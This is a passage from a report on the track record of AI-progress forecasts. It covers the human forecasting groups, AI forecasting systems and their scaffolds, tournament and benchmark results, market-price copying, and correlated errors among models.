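Todd's October 2026 article compares the widest range of groups over the previous 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that researchers underestimated it less, and that company leaders mostly overestimated it a little. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

Todd's comparison is informal. He set published forecasts beside later results, but the groups didn't all answer the same questions and he didn't apply a common scoring rule. He also has a stake in the conclusion, because he writes a newsletter about AGI and argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he judges his own forecasts too slow as well. As a LEAP panellist, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and it had reached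 94% by September 2026.

Some of Todd's evidence is easy to check. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme, put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd also says that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, but that estimate comes from the group that wrote it.

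AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports worse results for prominent people. By September, five of its 11 public predictions had settled, and four of those had failed. Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The researcher Geoffrey Hinton made the fourth, saying in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The number of US radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The one success was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025.

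Five predictions are too few to rank anyone, and the site collects the most prominent claims, which are probably also the most extreme. The grading explains some of the difference from Todd's verdict, because it counts a claim that comes true a year late as a failure, just like one that never comes true. Company leaders rarely attach probabilities to their public claims, so analysts can't score them the way they score panellists.

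### One surprise or many?

Superforecasters have gotten so many AI questions wrong that their record looks very poor, but many of those errors may have a single cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, and that his own forecasts were often halfway between the two.

Suppose a forecaster gives the faster trend a 30% chance of continuing, and ten benchmarks will all beat the forecast if it does. If the trend continues, the forecaster has ten misses, but they all come from one mistake about a single event, and events given a 30% chance happen often. Someone who bet on the faster trend would have ten successes from one good call. By the formula for correlated errors, ten questions with a correlation of 0.9 provide only about as much evidence as 1.1 independent ones.

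The same problem affects the four AI results from the 2022 tournament. For each result, the experts' probability was between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and what happened would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. Someone who began by trusting both groups equally should then be almost 99% sure that the experts were the better guide to AI progress. If instead one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, produced all four results, only one ratio counts and the figure drops to between 69% and 79%. The truth is probably in between, since an Olympiad medal takes different abilities from a multiple-choice exam.

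### Which questions get asked

Organisers of forecasting contests like benchmarks because the scores are public and the questions settle quickly. But researchers usually build a benchmark from problems that current systems can't solve, and companies then work to raise their scores on it. Epoch AI notes that some company staff have the job of improving results on SWE-bench Verified. A contest based on benchmarks therefore favours people who expect rapid progress. An Open Philanthropy analyst found that the Metaculus crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated it on most other measures.

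METR's latest results suggest that forecasting questions about AI's judgment would favour different people than benchmark questions do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. For this update, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecaster who had predicted fast gains on work that a computer can check and slow gains elsewhere would have been right about both, but a benchmark contest would have rewarded only the prediction of fast gains.

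Neither side has clearly been more accurate about AI's economic effects. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Superforecasters and the AI Digest's respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue, while Todd's revenue forecast for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from the public record of earlier ones, which turned out to be impossible without strong extra assumptions. Even when a milestone is precisely defined, the published evidence about progress towards it can be too patchy to support a date, so some forecasters who got a date right may simply have been lucky.

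### Does a good record carry over to catastrophe?

Superforecasters gave a much lower probability of human extinction from AI than experts did, and their poor record on AI progress isn't a clear reason to discount that estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the settled questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The more accurate groups weren't consistently more or less worried, and the correlations between accuracy and long-term risk estimates were near zero and not statistically significant.

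This is evidence against a strong link, but a modest one could still exist. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance. A score from 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, and noise shrinks correlations. If only 30% of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.16.

Caviola and Saad found much the same in their survey on digital minds. They measured how well participants predicted their peers' answers and tested whether this correlated with about 50 other responses. Four of the correlations were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce two or three, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. They caution that skill at predicting colleagues' opinions may be a poor guide to whether a person's own opinions are right.

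A forecaster with a proven record on AI progress has shown skill at only part of predicting extinction risk. The probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 is roughly the chance that sufficiently powerful AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that it would kill everyone. Benchmark results bear mainly on the first number. Suppose the superforecasters' 0.38% came from a 50% chance of such AI and a 0.76% chance that it would then be fatal. If fast progress persuaded them to raise the 50% to 80%, their estimate would rise only to about 0.6%, still far below the experts' 3%. Most of the disagreement in this example is over whether humans could control such a system, and no forecaster has a track record on that.

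Critics of the superforecasters can reply that forecasts of AI progress and of its danger are linked. Someone who underestimates how capable AI will become may also underestimate how hard it would be to control, and faster progress leaves less time to prepare. This argument is reasonable, but the tournament's results can't confirm it, because the people who forecast AI and the other subjects best disagreed about the danger.

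More of the tournament's questions settle in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, that will count heavily against the superforecasters on AI progress. The questions about disasters will reveal less, because both groups gave most of them very low probabilities for 2030.

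## What changes when AI systems do the forecasting?

Nearly all the forecasters compared so far have been people, but AI systems now compete in forecasting tournaments, and companies sell forecasts that software produces in minutes. An AI system has no age, party or savings, but whether using one removes the problem of participant composition depends on where its forecasts come from.

### How an AI forecaster works

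An AI forecasting system is built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model's training stops at a certain date, so builders add a "scaffold", a program that feeds it recent news and guides it through a series of steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the scaffold of one leading company, Cassi AI. The scaffold splits the question into smaller ones, searches for up-to-date information and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several language models then each produce a forecast, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final number.

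Metaculus publishes the instructions for its own bots. Each model receives the question, the resolution criteria and a news summary. Before giving a probability, it must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be "no" and one way it could be "yes". It must also put extra weight on the status quo, since the world changes slowly most of the time.

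A model's answer varies from run to run, so builders usually collect several forecasts and take the mean or median. Some also limit how extreme the result can be. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) raises any combined probability below 5% to 5% and lowers any above 95% to 95%, because its scoring rule sets no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake.

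In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and put the chance at 7%. A system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the question. The three forecasts are close, but nobody will know until 2040 whether they are right.

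### How accurate are they?

The Metaculus contest between bots and ten professional forecasters began in 2024. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Wilson gives the scores of the best bots as a team, where a negative score means that the professionals were more accurate:

| Season | Bot team's score | Significant lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
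| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring result comes from 99 shared questions, and its 95% range runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been slightly better. Individual professionals had a clearer lead over the bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. The best bot scored −4.51 against the professional team in spring, while the ten bots together scored −1.25. That suggests the top bots make partly different mistakes, which averaging can cancel.

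The Metaculus Cup is an open contest with about fifty questions a season. People took the first two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's bot came third. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot led the summer cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches, and luck matters a great deal over fifty questions. The current cup opened in late August and ends on 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

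The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores AI systems on questions generated from data such as share prices and on questions taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In July 2026 the institute reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap like the measured one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. On the questions from platforms and markets alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median, the first AI system to do so.

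AI systems passed the general public earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* scores the main groups on one scale, partly by guesswork. The average person scores 0, the best general-purpose AI model 20, a crowd of forecasters 25, the best specialised AI system 30 and professional forecasters 35. Those estimates date from August. In the summer tournament results since then, the professionals' lead as a team was too small to detect.

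### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, disputes the ForecastBench result, mainly because the superforecasters' scores come from a single round in July 2024, when they worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little. They normally forecast in teams and revise their answers, both of which improve accuracy. To compare the 2024 scores with those of newer AI systems, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, adjusts statistically for how hard the questions are. The institute accepts that this adjustment grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

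The comparison may also favour the humans. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* called it unfair to compare one model's forecast with the median of a group of superforecasters, since a median is usually more accurate than the individual forecasts.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) measured how much seeing the price helps. On the benchmark's scale, answering 50% every time scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The institute's baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

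Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown, and none did significantly better after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest to doing so. So most of the models' apparent skill on these questions comes from the human traders.

Copying can't explain the Metaculus results so easily, because the bots there never saw the professionals' answers. Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals lead "by a large margin", but that lead had already shrunk to 1.25 points in the spring round.

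### Do AI forecasters make the same mistakes?

An AI system that starts from a market price also picks up any skew the traders introduced. If men with money in cryptocurrency pushed the price too high, the system's forecast will probably be too high as well.

AI forecasters may also resemble one another, because many run on the same few models and retrieve the same news. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 settled Metaculus questions, without a news search, and measured a correlation of 0.77 between the three models' errors. All three also leaned towards "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their Brier scores, 0.161 to 0.183, were about twice the Metaculus crowd's 0.084.

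That correlation probably exaggerates how alike the models are. The error on a yes-or-no question is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone. Someone who always answers 40% and someone who always answers 60% disagree about every question, yet their errors are perfectly correlated. Spiro also takes the much lower correlations for people from earlier research, not from people answering these 568 questions.

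Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, compared the models' probabilities with one another instead. On 113 questions from 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar answers, although three different companies built them. The answers from Grok 4 and a model that Mantic had trained on past forecasting questions were less similar.

Differences matter because of an exact rule for averages:

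squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

Suppose two models give probabilities of 60% and 80% to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 10 points from the combined forecast of 70%, so the rule subtracts 0.01 (0.1 squared), and the combined forecast has a squared error of 0.09. If both models had given 70%, combining them would not have reduced the error.

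Aitchison and colleagues then tried every way of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one. The best combination used two from Mantic's own model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Dropping Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, although Grok was only the third most accurate model alone. Dropping Gemini or GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. The paper gives no margins of error, so the ranking of these losses is more certain than their sizes.

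AI forecasters may share more errors as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors overlapped, even when different companies had built them.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a simulation in which ten AI agents, built mainly on a small Llama model, traded on 50 questions. If the agents had erred independently at their average rate, all ten would have been right or all ten wrong on about one question in 300. Instead, the results clustered at those two extremes. Strong agreement in such a market can therefore mean that it is either right or badly wrong, and the price doesn't distinguish the two.

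Bots running on the same model can also skew a median, because it gives every participant equal weight. Suppose the forecasts of 60 people are spread evenly from 10% to 50%, with a median of 30%. If 40 bots running on one model join and all enter 10%, the median falls to about 17%, even though the bots have added roughly one opinion.

People who use a model's forecasts can also pass on its errors. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models', but no more than expected if both were moving towards the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before the launch with those of early 2023, when few people can have relied on ChatGPT for forecasting. De Neufville says top human forecasters now use AI to find information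 and supplement their analysis.

### AI systems as traders

A bot's influence on a prediction market depends on how much money it has. One company founder told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the easy profits had gone and similar systems were competing for the rest. People whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it, so stories like this are weak evidence about the typical AI trader.

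*Prediction Arena* (2026) systematically tests AI models as traders on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Polymarket the models can search the whole exchange, but filters steer them towards contracts with enough money and trading. If commercial bots use similar filters, they will do little to correct prices in the thinly traded markets on AGI.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The more models there were, the closer the price stayed to fair value. But the models could judge accurately how far the price was from fair value, which nobody can do for an AGI contract. Each simulated market also used models from a single family, so the result is weak evidence about markets that mix model families.

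A market price should also combine what different traders know. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) tested this with AI traders, and in the hardest version of the test the traders fell short of what textbook theory predicts. That version resembles a well-known logic puzzle in which people must work out what others know from how they act, and the models' training text almost certainly included the puzzle's solution.

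### Experts, a crowd and three AI systems on the same questions

Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists that surveys experts about American democracy. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows the Metaculus crowd's probabilities next to those of three AI systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, along with the reasoning each system gave. For six main events, it also includes forecasts from the group's expert survey.

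Each event has two expert figures, the raw median and a version corrected for the experts' pessimism. The correction is similar to those that analysts apply to unrepresentative samples, but it adjusts for a known bias in the answers instead of for who answered. Bright Line Watch describes no such correction for the crowd or the AI systems. Anyone comparing the AI forecasts with the experts' therefore has to choose which expert figure to use.

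The dates differ too. Mantic's forecasts date from 16 June, the expert survey closed on 27 July and the Metaculus figures are from 11 August. A gap between Mantic and the experts could reflect six weeks of news.

Agreement among the three AI systems would also be weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters if the systems run on similar models or found the same Metaculus pages. The six shared events are too few to rank anyone. Even the 99 questions in Metaculus' spring tournament did not show a clear difference in accuracy between bots and professionals, and with similar variation between questions, six would give a margin of error about four times as wide.

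### What nobody has tested

Most of the questions used for these scores resolve within months. The spring tournament covered events from January to May, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in April that the benchmark's resolved questions skewed towards the shortest horizons. No AI forecaster has a track record on events ten or twenty years away.

AI systems have a second gap on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Many forecasts about AI take this form, such as the date of AGI if it comes before 2100, or economic growth if progress is rapid. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers Alexander spoke to thought the systems had since improved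 but still trailed top superforecasters.

Policymakers often need to know what a decision would cause, which is harder still to forecast. A bad economy may help the opposition win an election and then persist, so a forecast of the economy after an opposition victory doesn't show what the victory would cause. The institute is studying this with the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

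Good forecasters have done worst at predicting AI progress, and AI forecasters have the same problem. Alexander reports that earlier in the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. OpenAI released a solution to one in September.

Some methods that work elsewhere could cause such errors. An instruction to favour the status quo helps on most news questions but pulls forecasts of AI towards slow progress. A 5% floor on probabilities does little harm in a tournament, but it would raise both the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI and the AI experts' 3% to 5%.

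A model's training text is another possible source of error. Much of the writing about AGI comes from people who think about it a great deal, so a model may have absorbed the opinions of rationalist forums, company leaders and their critics in proportion to how much each group publishes. Spiro found that before ChatGPT, the models' errors varied by subject in much the same way as the Metaculus crowd's (a correlation of 0.87). This would be expected if the models had learned human biases from text, but the correlation is based on only five subjects.

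Nobody seems to have measured how much the opinions a model reads affect its forecast of when AGI will arrive. A researcher could test this by giving the same model essays by sceptics and then essays by enthusiasts, and recording how far its date moved. A system that searches the news for an answer will also find the Metaculus date and the expert panel's median. If it relies on them, combining its forecast with theirs counts the same people twice.
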